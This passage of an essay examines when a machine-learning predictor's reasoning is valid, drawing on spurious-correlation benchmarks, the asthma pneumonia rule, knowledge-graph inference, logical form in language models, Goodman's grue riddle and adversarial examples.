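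Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the first judgement into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). In the training images, 95 per cent of each kind appear on the matching background, but in the test images only half do. Based on the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), a rule that used only the background would be right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images and for exactly half of the 5,794 test images.

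Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinary network was 97.3 per cent accurate on images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training data, but only 60 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They then trained a network to minimise its loss on whichever combination it handled worst, while strongly penalising large weights. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 84.6 per cent, and accuracy on the usual mix fell to 96.6 per cent.

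Whether that is a good trade depends on where people will use the network. The ordinary network makes slightly fewer mistakes on photographs with the usual mix of birds and backgrounds, but a biologist counting mallards in a wood needs the other one. Treating the background as irrelevant is also odd for these labels, since people call a species a waterbird because of where it lives. It makes sense only if we count a mallard as a waterbird even when it walks into the trees.

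Bell and Wang make a similar point with a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection in which each picture has one label from a list of 1,000. The picture is labelled "tench", a freshwater fish, but it shows an angler holding up his catch. The list includes "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". By the relevance standard, only the pixels of the fish should count, and a classifier that responded to the hands around it would be using a spurious feature. But the angler was probably the photographer's subject, and if the list had included "angler", the same hands would have been relevant.

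Harmfulness can also conflict with generalisability. Much online abuse is aimed at minorities, so a comment that mentions gay people is more likely to be abusive than one that doesn't. Bell and Wang accept that this correlation is true and stable, but a moderation system that relies on it will flag harmless comments in which people mention that they are gay.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one program learned a readable rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule reflected a true pattern in the records. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and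 the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

This explanation is the doctors' interpretation. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they considered the rule and said it was probably a true pattern. Their interpretation is plausible, but testing it would mean withholding care from people with asthma.

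The rule does well by several standards. Asthma is relevant to pneumonia, and doctors consider it too, though they draw the opposite conclusion. The correlation held in the test data and should hold wherever hospitals treat asthma patients the same way. It may even be causal, because according to the doctors, asthma led to intensive care, which lowered the risk of death. The rule becomes a problem only when a hospital uses the prediction to decide whom to send home.

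Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care, which is their usual care, but 30 per cent would die at home. Among other patients, 11 per cent die with usual care and 15 per cent would die at home. A model trained on hospital records estimates P(death | asthma, usual care), which is 5 per cent, and so ranks asthma patients as the safest to send home. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs P(death | asthma, sent home), which is 30 per cent. The model's estimate is correct for asthma patients who get intensive care, but sending them home because of it would remove the treatment that keeps their risk low.

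The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but its members rejected them for use on patients because, although they could have corrected the asthma problem, they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more transparent model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so an expert can inspect and change each contribution. The model learned the asthma pattern again and also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. An expert can set the asthma score to zero or make it positive, but the records do not show how large it should be, because they contain too little data on how such patients fare without intensive care.

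In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana writes that a model's correctness "depends on how model will be used". He calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### Generalising to what

Bell and Wang object that researchers who judge correlations by generalisability rarely specify which new data a correlation has to hold in, even though this standard looks like the most objective of the four because a test can measure it. If a correlation has to hold in all possible data, none passes, because for any feature that predicts a label in the training data, we can describe another collection in which the feature goes with a different label. For grass, this could be photographs of camels in fields. For the shape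 of a cow, it could be photographs of cow-shaped statues, or of cows in a country where people use the word "cow" for camels. Bell and Wang compare this with David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem (1997), according to which no optimisation method beats any other on average over all possible problems.

A predictor that computes the correct answer for every input will stay correct under any change in the mix of inputs if the same input always has the same answer, as in Vandenburgh's example of a predictor that reports whether x is 1. X-rays don't meet this condition, because two patients can have similar films when only one has pneumonia. Assuming that the answers stay fixed also excludes the country with the different word for camels, so anyone who assumes this has already started to state a range.

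Even very wide ranges have limits. Arjovsky and colleagues include environments in which "we switch off the Sun", but they hold fixed how an answer's causes produce it. Sagawa and colleagues set a precise range by requiring good performance on any mixture of their four combinations of bird and background, but they chose those combinations because they already regarded the background as spurious. They also warn that if the range is too wide, a model trained to withstand implausible conditions will be too pessimistic about ordinary ones.

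*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes the range in its definition by specifying two distributions, one for training and one for use. A feature is spurious if, in training, it adds information about the answer beyond what the core features provide, but adds none in use. Under this definition, a feature that identifies the hospital can be spurious for a detector that will be used in Indiana but not for one that will be used only at the two original hospitals. The definition is too narrow in one respect. If hospitals began sending asthma patients home, asthma would still carry information about the risk of death, but it would indicate a higher risk instead of a lower one. It would therefore not count as spurious, even though a predictor that relied on the old pattern would do worse than one that ignored asthma.

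Leaving the range unstated causes practical problems. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 training methods, most of them meant to prevent reliance on spurious correlations. The method that did best on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. This is partly because spurious correlations seem to contribute little to the difficulty of NICO++, so the two benchmarks measure different things. Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most like their own problem, not by its average across all benchmarks.

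### Opinion or purpose

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness often reflects what a developer or user wants and is rarely a property of the data. If bad reasoning is reasoning from spurious correlations, then whether reasoning is bad might also be a matter of opinion.

There is a good case for this view. A set of photographs does not determine whether the task is to find the fish or to describe the scene. Developers cannot write down in advance everything they want a predictor to do, and Bell and Wang observe that developers typically investigate spurious correlations only after a test has exposed a failure. They can then seem to have decided what the task was after seeing an answer they disliked. Some disagreements also persist when everyone knows the facts. Two people who accept that most nurses are women may still disagree about whether an image generator asked for "a nurse" should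 nearly always show a woman.

The asthma case supports a different view, that validity is relative to a purpose but not a matter of opinion. An insurer can accept the asthma rule and a doctor can reject it without contradiction, because both can agree that it is good for the insurer's purpose and bad for the doctor's. Once the purpose is fixed, people can be mistaken about whether the grounds serve it. If the 1990s project had used its neural networks to decide admissions, the sincere approval of everyone involved would not have made asthma patients any safer.

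The second view seems right about validity. Once people have chosen what a predictor is for, whether its grounds support its answers for that purpose is not up to them. The dispute about nurses is over what the image generator should do, so more statistics would not settle it. Harmfulness is a separate issue from bad reasoning. A mention of gay people may be some evidence that a comment is abusive, but a company can still have a good moral reason not to let its system use that evidence.

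Judging reasoning relative to a purpose would be too permissive if developers could pick the purpose after seeing the results. The Covid detector described earlier was excellent at recognising which collection an X-ray came from, and someone could defend its reasoning as valid for that task. But hospitals would have used it to diagnose patients, so diagnosis is the purpose that matters. Besides the kind of patient and the label to predict, the purpose has to include how the prediction will be used and what its user already knows. The asthma rule fails because of what the hospital would do with the prediction, and the portable scanner is a poor ground because the doctor already knows about it.

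## Whether a valid inference depends on what the relation means

If A is west of B, then B is east of A. People accept this inference without data on where towns are or a theory of how they got there, and it holds no matter who makes it. It seems valid because of what "west" and "east" mean. A predictor with no information about directions could still learn the right answer from examples, which raises the question of whether its reasoning would lack anything.

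### Formal and material inference

"All whales are mammals, and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air" remains a good inference if we consistently replace its nouns with others, because its form alone supports the conclusion. The inference about A and B depends on its content, since replacing a word can turn it into the bad inference "A is north of B, so B is east of A". In *Inference and Meaning* (1953), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars revived the medieval term "material" for inferences of this kind. Robert Brandom built a theory of language on them in *Making It Explicit* (1994).

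Inferentialism, as Allen (2026) summarises it in *Elenchus*, holds that the meaning of a sentence is its role in inference: what it follows from, what follows from it, and what it is incompatible with. Someone who moves from "it is raining" to "the streets will be wet" is using part of what "raining" means. Logical words come later and let people state inferences they already accept, as in "if it rains, the streets will be wet". Brandom therefore explains formal validity in terms of material inferences like the one about rain. On his account, a good inference is good by its form if no replacement of its non-logical words would make it bad.

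The traditional reply is that the inference about A and B leaves out a premise everybody knows: if one thing is west of another, the other is east of it. The conclusion follows from the argument's form once this premise is added. On this view, material inferences are abbreviated formal inferences, and logic needs only one kind of validity.

One answer is that a reasoner has to follow a rule at some point, because nobody reaches a conclusion by adding premises forever. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't accept its conclusion until Achilles adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts that too, then asks for another of the same kind. The regress doesn't show that the rule must be about west and east, so a defender of hidden premises can stop at a purely formal rule.

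Sellars had a different argument, based on what would have been the case. Suppose all ten coins in Smith's pocket are silver. It doesn't follow that a copper coin would have been silver if he had put it there. But if A had been west of B, B would have been east of A. The hidden premise must therefore be more than a summary of actual cases, and Sellars held that in making these stronger statements we endorse rules of inference. If he is right, adding the premise only restates the material rule as a premise. His claim about rules is open to doubt, because a philosopher can explain "would have been" by comparing possible worlds, as the definition of safe belief does, without mentioning rules of inference.

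This dispute matters less for judging a predictor than it may seem. A hidden premise can make any inference formally valid, even the Covid detector's step from marker to disease. The two cases differ because only one of the added premises deserves acceptance, and we cannot tell which from the form of the arguments.

### Triples, rules and confidence

Researchers can use knowledge graphs to test how well a predictor performs without meanings. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of an entity, a relation and another entity. *SEMMA* (Arun, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. The triple (Q42, P27, Q145) records that the novelist Douglas Adams was a citizen of the United Kingdom. The English names are labels attached to the codes, so researchers can withhold them from a predictor without removing any facts.

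These databases have large gaps. *Emulating the Human Mind* (Khojasteh, Farjami and colleagues, 2023) reports that Freebase, another well-known graph, lacked a birthplace for 71 per cent of the people in it. A predictor's task is to fill such gaps by answering questions of the form (entity, relation, ?).

One way to do this is to look for rules, such as:

nationality(X, Z) ← born in(X, Y) ∧ located in(Y, Z)

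The rule is that if X was born in Y, and Y is in the country Z, then X has the nationality of Z. A rule's confidence is the share of cases meeting its conditions for which the graph also contains its conclusion. If the graph gives birthplaces and countries for 1,000 people, and lists the country of birth as the nationality of 800 of them, the confidence is 0.8.

Some rules seem to hold because of what the relations mean. *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (Douglas, Simkin and colleagues, 2021) mentions that if one region borders another, the second borders the first, and that a person's native language is one of the languages she speaks. Other rules are only likely to give the right answer, such as the rule that people speak the official language of the place where they work.

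Confidence does not distinguish these two kinds. If the graph records a native language for 100 people but lists the languages they speak for only 30 of them, the rule about native languages has a confidence of at most 0.3, although it has hardly any real exceptions. In a graph of three films whose producers all happened to cast their spouses, "the producer's spouse is in the cast" would have a confidence of 1.

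### True facts from unreasonable paths

The rule about spouses is a real example from *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which studies predictors that answer a question by moving from entity to entity through a graph and then offer the path as an explanation. One path goes from the film *Veer-Zaara* to its producer, Aditya Chopra, then to his wife, Rani Mukherjee, and leads to the conclusion that she was in the cast. The conclusion is correct, but she married Chopra ten years after the film came out.

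Lv and colleagues wanted to know how often such paths give a good reason. They built a graph of 15,817 entities, 182 relations and 176,524 triples from Wikidata. For each fact set aside for testing, they collected every path of up to three steps that led to the right answer. These paths, about 16 million, were too many to grade, so they replaced the entities in each path with variables, which reduced the paths to 96,019 rules. They then took the 15,458 rules to which the rule-mining program AnyBURL had assigned a confidence of at least 0.01, and sampled up to ten actual paths for each. Annotators marked these 102,694 paths as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and each rule's score was the average for its paths. For the remaining rules, Lv and colleagues used averages from smaller samples. The paper is unclear about how many people graded each path.

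They found that more than 60 per cent of the paths predictors produced were unreasonable. In one case, a predictor correctly answered that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but its path relied on the cities where people were born and died. Most people die of natural causes, so a path through almost any city would tend to reach the right answer.

Lv and colleagues also gave each predictor an overall score out of 100, which combined how often it found a path to the right answer with how people graded the path. The best path-following predictor scored 30.6 and AnyBURL scored 38.0. Choosing the best-graded path for every fact would have scored only 63.4. Many true facts, such as causes of death, don't follow from the other facts in the graph by any path that people find reasonable.

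Lv and colleagues call what they measured interpretability, and it is not quite the same as validity. It isn't formal validity, because the annotators gave high marks to inferring that Sheryl Crow plays the guitar from the facts that she is a guitarist and that guitarists use guitars. That is a good material inference. (The same path for Carly Simon got only 0.5, so the marks are not entirely consistent.)

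The annotators' grades don't measure reliability either, because the study collected only paths that ended in a true fact. A rule that is right once in a hundred cases would have looked as successful to them as one that is right 99 times.

The score of 0 for the rule about spouses also seems too low if the question is whether marriage to a film's producer is any evidence of being in its cast. If a film has ten listed cast members, a random entity from this graph has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being one of them. The producer's spouse has a chance of roughly 1 in 100 or better, since the rule's confidence was at least 0.01. Some of that advantage arises because the spouse is a person, while many entities are places or organisations, but producers do sometimes cast their spouses. The annotators were probably asking whether being married to the producer makes someone a cast member, which it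 doesn't.

So the score measures whether people recognise a connection as a reason. For films and musicians, that is a fair guide to which material inferences are good. It would be a worse guide in pharmacology, where an annotator might reject a path only because she didn't know the mechanism behind it.

Confidence is a poor substitute for these judgements. Lv and colleagues had people directly grade about 300 paths from each predictor. Scores based on annotated rules differed from these grades by 1.8 points on average. Scores based on confidence differed by 11.8 to 18.5 points, even though the researchers had chosen the cut-offs to match human grades as closely as possible.

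Khojasteh and colleagues replaced the annotators with a language model. They turned each mined rule into a pair of sentences, used a model trained on such pairs to score whether the first implies the second, and deleted rules with low scores. They report better predictions and more reliable explanations. The meaning of the relations therefore contributed to the results, although it entered through a model that had learned from examples of human judgements.

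### Giving every relation the same label

Many predictors for knowledge graphs don't state any rules. One of the best known, TransE, gives each entity a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions and each relation an arrow, written μ. Training adjusts the positions and arrows until adding a relation's arrow to an entity's position gives a point near the right answer. Such a system can still represent a rule. If μ₁ + μ₂ ≈ μ₃, then following relation 1 and then relation 2 leads to about the same place as following relation 3. Researchers often credited the success of these systems to rules of this kind.

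Douglas and colleagues tested the explanation by removing what the rules would need. Their benchmark, drawn from Wikidata, had 2.5 million entities and 535 types of relation. For each question, the predictor had to rank the correct answer among 500 wrong ones picked at random. It scored 1 if the correct answer came first, 1/2 if second, 1/10 if tenth, and so on. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank, and random ordering would give about 0.014.

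TransE scored 0.43. When Douglas and colleagues gave every relation the same label in both training and testing, so that "spouse", "employer" and "official language" became indistinguishable, the score fell only to 0.36. TransE seemed to need little information about which relation a question concerned, let alone any rules connecting relations.

But the questions were too easy. If the question is which language a person speaks, a predictor can usually find the correct answer because it is the only language on the list. Wikidata has about 250 languages, so 500 entities picked at random from 2.5 million have about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Only about a tenth of the test questions had any wrong answers of the right type. A simple model that ignored the person or place in the question, and ranked candidates only by how well they suited the relation, scored 0.42. Once the labels are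 removed, a predictor has no information that the answer should be a language, but it can still rank entities higher if they are well connected or close to the person in the graph, which random entities seldom are.

Douglas and colleagues therefore made the test harder by drawing half of the wrong answers from entities that often answer questions about the same relation. When the correct answer was German, for example, the wrong answers now included English and French. TransE scored 0.13 with the labels and 0.06 without them, a drop of more than half, compared with about a sixth on the easy test. The smaller drop on the easy test had shown only that most of its questions could be answered without the relation.

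This still does not show that TransE had learned rules. On the harder test, the simple model that ignored the person or place also scored 0.13, so the labels may have helped TransE only by indicating what kind of thing to look for. PairRE, a newer system, gives better evidence because it was the only one of the five systems tested that clearly beat the simple model, and its score fell from 0.28 to 0.10 without the labels. Another system, DistMult, improved from 0.11 to 0.14 without them.

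An artificial graph shows that a predictor can learn a rule it hardly needs. Douglas and colleagues built 2,499 separate triangles in which following relations 1 and 2 led to the same place as relation 3. TransE learned this rule almost exactly and scored 0.62, close to the best possible score of about 0.64. It still scored 0.58 when they fixed its relation vectors at random values, which prevented it from learning the rule. Learning the rule mattered more in a graph with many random links added, where TransE scored 0.48 with learned vectors and 0.25 with fixed random ones. A high score on a graph without such links is therefore weak evidence about whether a predictor used the rule.

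### Relations without names

Erasing the differences between relations removes more information than hiding their names. If "spouse" were renamed R17 and "employer" R18 throughout a graph, TransE would learn exactly what it learned before. But what it learned would be useless on another graph, where R17 might stand for "capital of". A predictor might therefore seem to need names to apply what it learned on one graph to another.

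It mostly doesn't. Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, trained a system called ULTRA on three graphs and used it unchanged on more than fifty others, with different entities and relations and no names. It works in three steps:

1. It draws a second graph, in which each point is a relation. Two relations are linked if they meet at an entity, and there are four kinds of link, depending on whether each relation starts or ends there. "Authored" ends at a book, where "genre" starts.
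2. It marks the relation in the question and passes numerical signals along these links, so that every relation gets a description relative to that one.
3. It uses the descriptions to search the original graph from the entity in the question.

The system learns how to use the four kinds of link, but nothing about books or authors. On unfamiliar graphs, its mean reciprocal rank averaged 0.395, compared with 0.344 for the best published systems trained on each graph separately.

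Later work makes this result look less dependent on ULTRA's design. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (Pradel, 2026) rewrote graphs so that each fact and each type of relation became an anonymous point. It then trained ordinary neural networks for half an hour on one graph of 4,245 facts. The best network averaged 0.356 on 40 unfamiliar benchmarks, not far below ULTRA's 0.373.

Relation names still help in some cases. Arun and colleagues built SEMMA, which adds them to ULTRA's method. A language model cleans up each relation's name and writes a short description of the relation, and SEMMA links relations whose texts are similar in meaning. The researchers compared SEMMA with ULTRA on 54 graphs, then on the 22 whose test facts had not appeared in the training data. They also ran a harder test, with questions about relations that had no facts in the graph given to the predictor.

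| Test | ULTRA (no names) | SEMMA (names) |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 graphs | 0.365 | 0.374 |
| 22 graphs without repeated facts | 0.347 | 0.353 |
| New relations, family graph (Metafam) | 0.098 | 0.180 |
| New relations, general graph (FBNELL) | 0.025 | 0.058 |

On average, the names added little, and they lowered the score by 0.088 on one graph of general knowledge and by 0.056 on a biomedical one. But when a relation is new, ULTRA has no pattern to work from, so it gives the same answers about a person for every new relation. It would not distinguish "mother of" from "employer of". A name connects the new relation with others that the system can already use. Even so, SEMMA's scores on these questions were low, and there were only 177 questions for one graph and 335 for the other.

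Names also helped with familiar relations in the family graph, where SEMMA gained 0.33. Family relations connect to one another in so many ways that ULTRA can hardly distinguish them using its four kinds of link, whereas a language model can infer from the names that "father of" is close to the reverse of "son of". Whether names help therefore depends largely on how much of a relation's behaviour the predictor can already infer from the facts.

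Recent systems look at more of those facts. *KGPFN* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses no names but examines true and false examples of the relation in the question, along with the entity's surroundings. It had the best average score on 57 graphs. Gao and colleagues explain why surroundings matter using the rule that infers a person's nationality from their birthplace. The rule gives the right answer for Demis Hassabis, who was born in London, but for the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who was born in Beijing, a predictor should also consider facts such as her post at Stanford. This agrees with Allen's description of material inference. A new fact can undermine a good material inference, whereas adding a premise to a formally valid argument never makes it invalid. For example, we can normally infer from rain that a street is wet, but not if we learn that the street has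 a roof.

### Logical form and everyday sense in language models

Language models are trained on text that contains the names of relations and shows how people use them. The models can also use logical forms, so researchers can test whether a relation's name or an argument's form determines a model's judgement when the two conflict.

For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 short arguments on ten patterns and asked models whether each conclusion follows. On six of the patterns, standard logic and everyday judgement disagree. The table shows four of these six patterns and one on which the two agree. Its last two columns show how often the models' answers matched everyday judgement. "Reasoning models" are those with extra training in writing long reasoning traces. The researchers told the other models to reason step by step.

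| Inference | Valid in standard logic | Acceptable in everyday reasoning | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and if it rains the ground gets wet, so the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | Yes | No | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| You must post the letter, so you must post it or burn it. | Yes | No | 12.5% | 50.0% |
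| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake. | No | Yes | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining. | No | Yes | 2.5% | 41.7% |

The inference about the blue car is valid because standard logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. People reject it because they expect the two parts of a conditional to be connected in content, as inferentialists would predict, and the sum has nothing to do with the car. The reasoning models almost never required such a connection.

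Ozeki and colleagues found that the four reasoning models were better at following strict formal logic when told to than at setting it aside. When told to use it, they did so in 92 to 99 per cent of the conflicting cases. When told to answer as people naturally would, two of them still followed formal logic about half the time, and the other two about a quarter of the time. The everyday answers came from the logic and linguistics literature rather than a large survey. All seven models tested were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so stronger recent models may do better. The scores cover only the final verdicts, not errors in the written steps.

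The opposite mistake is to let content influence a question about form. SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, included a task on this mistake in 2026. One example argues that not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. If we replace "canine" with "chair", the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. Models tend to call such arguments valid because the conclusion is plausible, and to reject valid arguments whose conclusions are implausible. This tendency is called the content effect. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in people and language models. The organisers ranked systems by a combination of high accuracy and a low content effect.

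The successful entries judged validity separately from meaning. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used pattern-matching and a language model to extract each argument's form, looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, and scored a perfect 100 on the basic English task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arguments in which placeholders stood for real things, and it was 96.34 per cent accurate. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that a still smaller model did poorly alone but became useful with a theorem prover. The paper also warns that the ranking formula could heavily penalise an accurate system for a very small content effect.

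These results fit the logicians' definition, on which a syllogism's validity does not depend on its content. But a program has to identify a syllogism's form before it can look it up, and that takes some knowledge of language, such as that "falls under the category of mammals" means the same as "is a mammal". A table of 24 forms also has no entry for A and B, because "west" and "east" are not logical words.

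### Whether meaning is more than a pattern of inferences

ULTRA's success may seem to favour inferentialism, since a relation's links to other relations were enough to answer most questions. An older view is that words have meaning because they represent things in the world, and that this explains which inferences are good. On that view, ULTRA answers questions about relations without understanding what those relations are.

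There is a simple argument that meaning goes beyond the pattern in a graph. If a graph's only relations are "west of" and "east of", every rule that holds in it still holds after the two names are swapped throughout. Each relation is still the reverse of the other, and if A is west of B and B is west of C, A is still west of C. The rules therefore don't determine which relation points towards the sunset, even though "west" and "east" differ in meaning.

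Inferentialists can answer that such a graph contains only a small part of the words' role. People also infer that the sun will set in the west and that someone facing north has west on her left. Sellars counted moves from perception into language and from language into action as part of a word's role, such as reading a compass and then turning left. The swap would fail if it had to preserve all of these. This is a good answer, but it brings inferentialism closer to its rival because the pattern now includes contact with the world.

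The swap does not affect the inference about A and B. That inference requires only that each relation be the reverse of the other, which is also true of "above" and "below". A predictor can therefore have what it needs for a particular inference without having the full meaning of the words. In the family graph, however, the predictor lacked what it needed, because it could not distinguish relations that the right answers depended on.

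A more serious problem for inferentialism is saying which patterns of inference count. In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with one rule that lets us infer "P tonk Q" from P and another that lets us infer Q from "P tonk Q". Together the rules let us infer any statement from any other, so a word can have clear rules of inference and still license bad inferences. Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that new rules are acceptable only if they yield no new conclusions in the old vocabulary, and Allen's system meets a condition of this kind when it adds logical words. Belnap's condition excludes "tonk", but it does not settle which material inferences were good to begin with.

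Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that inferentialism suits language models because the models produce language without referring to anything outside it. One of their reasons is that explaining meaning by truth would make the models' sentences meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. This reason is weak, because people who explain meaning by truth may accept that such sentences have meaning only for their readers. Also, Brandom's inferentialism is about which inferences are correct, but models learn from text that shows which inferences people tend to make.

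The same gap is starker in knowledge graphs, because they contain only facts. A rule mined from them summarises what has been true, like the observation about the coins in Smith's pocket. In Allen's system, the rules come from an expert instead. A language model suggests that some of her statements cannot all be true, and she withdraws one, refines one or rejects the suggestion. A rule enters the database only if she accepts the conflict. She may be mistaken, but she is judging what follows from what, and she can consider cases that never occurred.

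We could test a predictor for this difference by editing the graph, much as DeGrave and his colleagues edited X-rays. If we move A to the other side of B, the predictor's answer about B should change. If we give a film's producer a different spouse, its answer about the cast should stay the same, or nearly so. A predictor whose answer changed completely in both cases would be treating a coincidence of the film business like a rule about directions. In a small graph where both rules had held without exception, the recorded facts would provide no basis for treating them differently, however long the predictor trained. This is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about which past patterns we may project onto new cases.

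## Whether the concepts must be human ones

Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds, all of them green, and conclude that all emeralds are green. The inference seems good because every emerald they have seen is an instance of the generalisation. Goodman invented the word "grue". Let t be a future moment, such as the start of 2036. A thing is grue if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. All 1,000 emeralds are grue as well as green, so they are equally instances of "all emeralds are grue". But the two generalisations predict different colours for an emerald that miners first dig up in 2037. If all emeralds are grue, that one will be blue, although no emerald will have changed colour. The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* conclude that instances do not confirm every generalisation they fit.

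"Grue" looks artificial because its definition combines two colours and includes a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before t, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", so for her the definition of "green" includes a date. The philosopher Richard Swinburne objected that we can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell whether it is grue. This difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the properties we can check without knowing the date should be the ones that continue.

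A predictor faces the same problem, and a held-out test doesn't help, because the held-out emeralds also come from before t. To project a concept is to extend it from cases one has seen to cases one has not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates we can project from those we can't. The data alone do not supply that distinction. For example, the training pictures for the network that sorted stars from moons fitted a rule about shape and a rule about location equally well.

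### Past use and natural kinds

Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched. People have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since for all we know our habits are a historical accident. On Goodman's answer, we aren't justified in projecting a predictor's unfamiliar concepts, because nobody has a record of using them. But if predictors used those concepts successfully for long enough, the concepts would have their own record, and human concepts would be privileged only because people started first.

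W. V. Quine gave a more reassuring answer in 1969. He thought that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, which he called "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection" (reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Ancestors whose groupings matched the regularities of nature predicted better and left more descendants. Groups that match these regularities are natural kinds, and chemical elements are the standard example.

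Natural selection can't by itself explain why green is better than grue. The moment t has not yet arrived, so an ancestor who projected grue would have found just as much to eat. Quine was relying on existing science, not trying to justify it from nothing. His answer also gives human concepts only limited support, because our ancestors needed to recognise fruit and predators, not proteins or the signs of disease on an X-ray. Quine expected mature sciences to replace the inborn sense of similarity with standards drawn from their theories, so a follower of Quine should welcome a predictor's strange concepts if they fit nature better than ours.

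### An argument for human concepts

These ideas suggest an argument that valid reasoning requires human concepts:

1. Any set of examples fits many concepts that agree about those examples but disagree about new cases.
2. A prediction about a new case therefore has good grounds only if it projects a concept that deserves to be projected.
3. Only human concepts deserve to be projected, because only they have proved themselves through long use or natural selection.
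4. A predictor therefore reasons validly only if it uses human concepts.

The first premise is Goodman's and is hard to deny. The second is plausible if valid reasoning excludes luck, since a person who projects an unsuitable concept can be right only by luck. The third is much weaker. A good record for human concepts is no evidence against concepts that nobody has tried. Long use also doesn't guarantee a good record, since astrologers have projected the signs of the zodiac for about two thousand years.

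One could replace the third premise with a claim about what people can check. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher Ratti discusses, held that learning systems have their own perspective on what they study, because they build internal representations that scientists often can't translate into their own terms. Ratti's "tracking" condition for scientific control requires that scientists can establish that a system responds to the standards of their field, for example that it classifies a picture as a cat because of the pixels that show the cat. They can't establish this if the features it uses have no human description. Ratti still thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic, because scientists control other parts of the work. The revised premise supports only the conclusion that people can't inspect such reasoning, which might still be good.

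The argument also fails to separate the concept in a question from the concepts in the grounds for an answer. A predictor that has to say whether a photograph shows a dog must use "dog" for the animals that people call dogs, or it is answering some other question. It does not follow that it has to recognise them by their ears and tails. (Bell and Wang's standard of human-likeness, by contrast, applies to the grounds.)

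### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a predictor give a wrong answer. Buckner describes a famous case in which researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers took such errors to show that networks had learned random quirks of their training data, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks had learned patterns that really do predict the label.

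They treat a feature as a function f that gives a number for each input x, where the label y is either 1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if this average stays above some number γ after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

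A feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel averages 0.02 in pictures of dogs and −0.02 in pictures of cats, varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing from the sign of a single pixel would be right only 50.8 per cent of the time. But the sum of all the pixels averages 200 for dogs and −200 for cats, with a standard deviation of only 100, so its sign is right about 97.7 per cent of the time. An adversary who darkens every pixel of the dog pictures by 0.04, a twenty-fifth of a standard deviation, moves their average sum to −200, and the same rule then classifies about 97.7 per cent of the dogs as cats.

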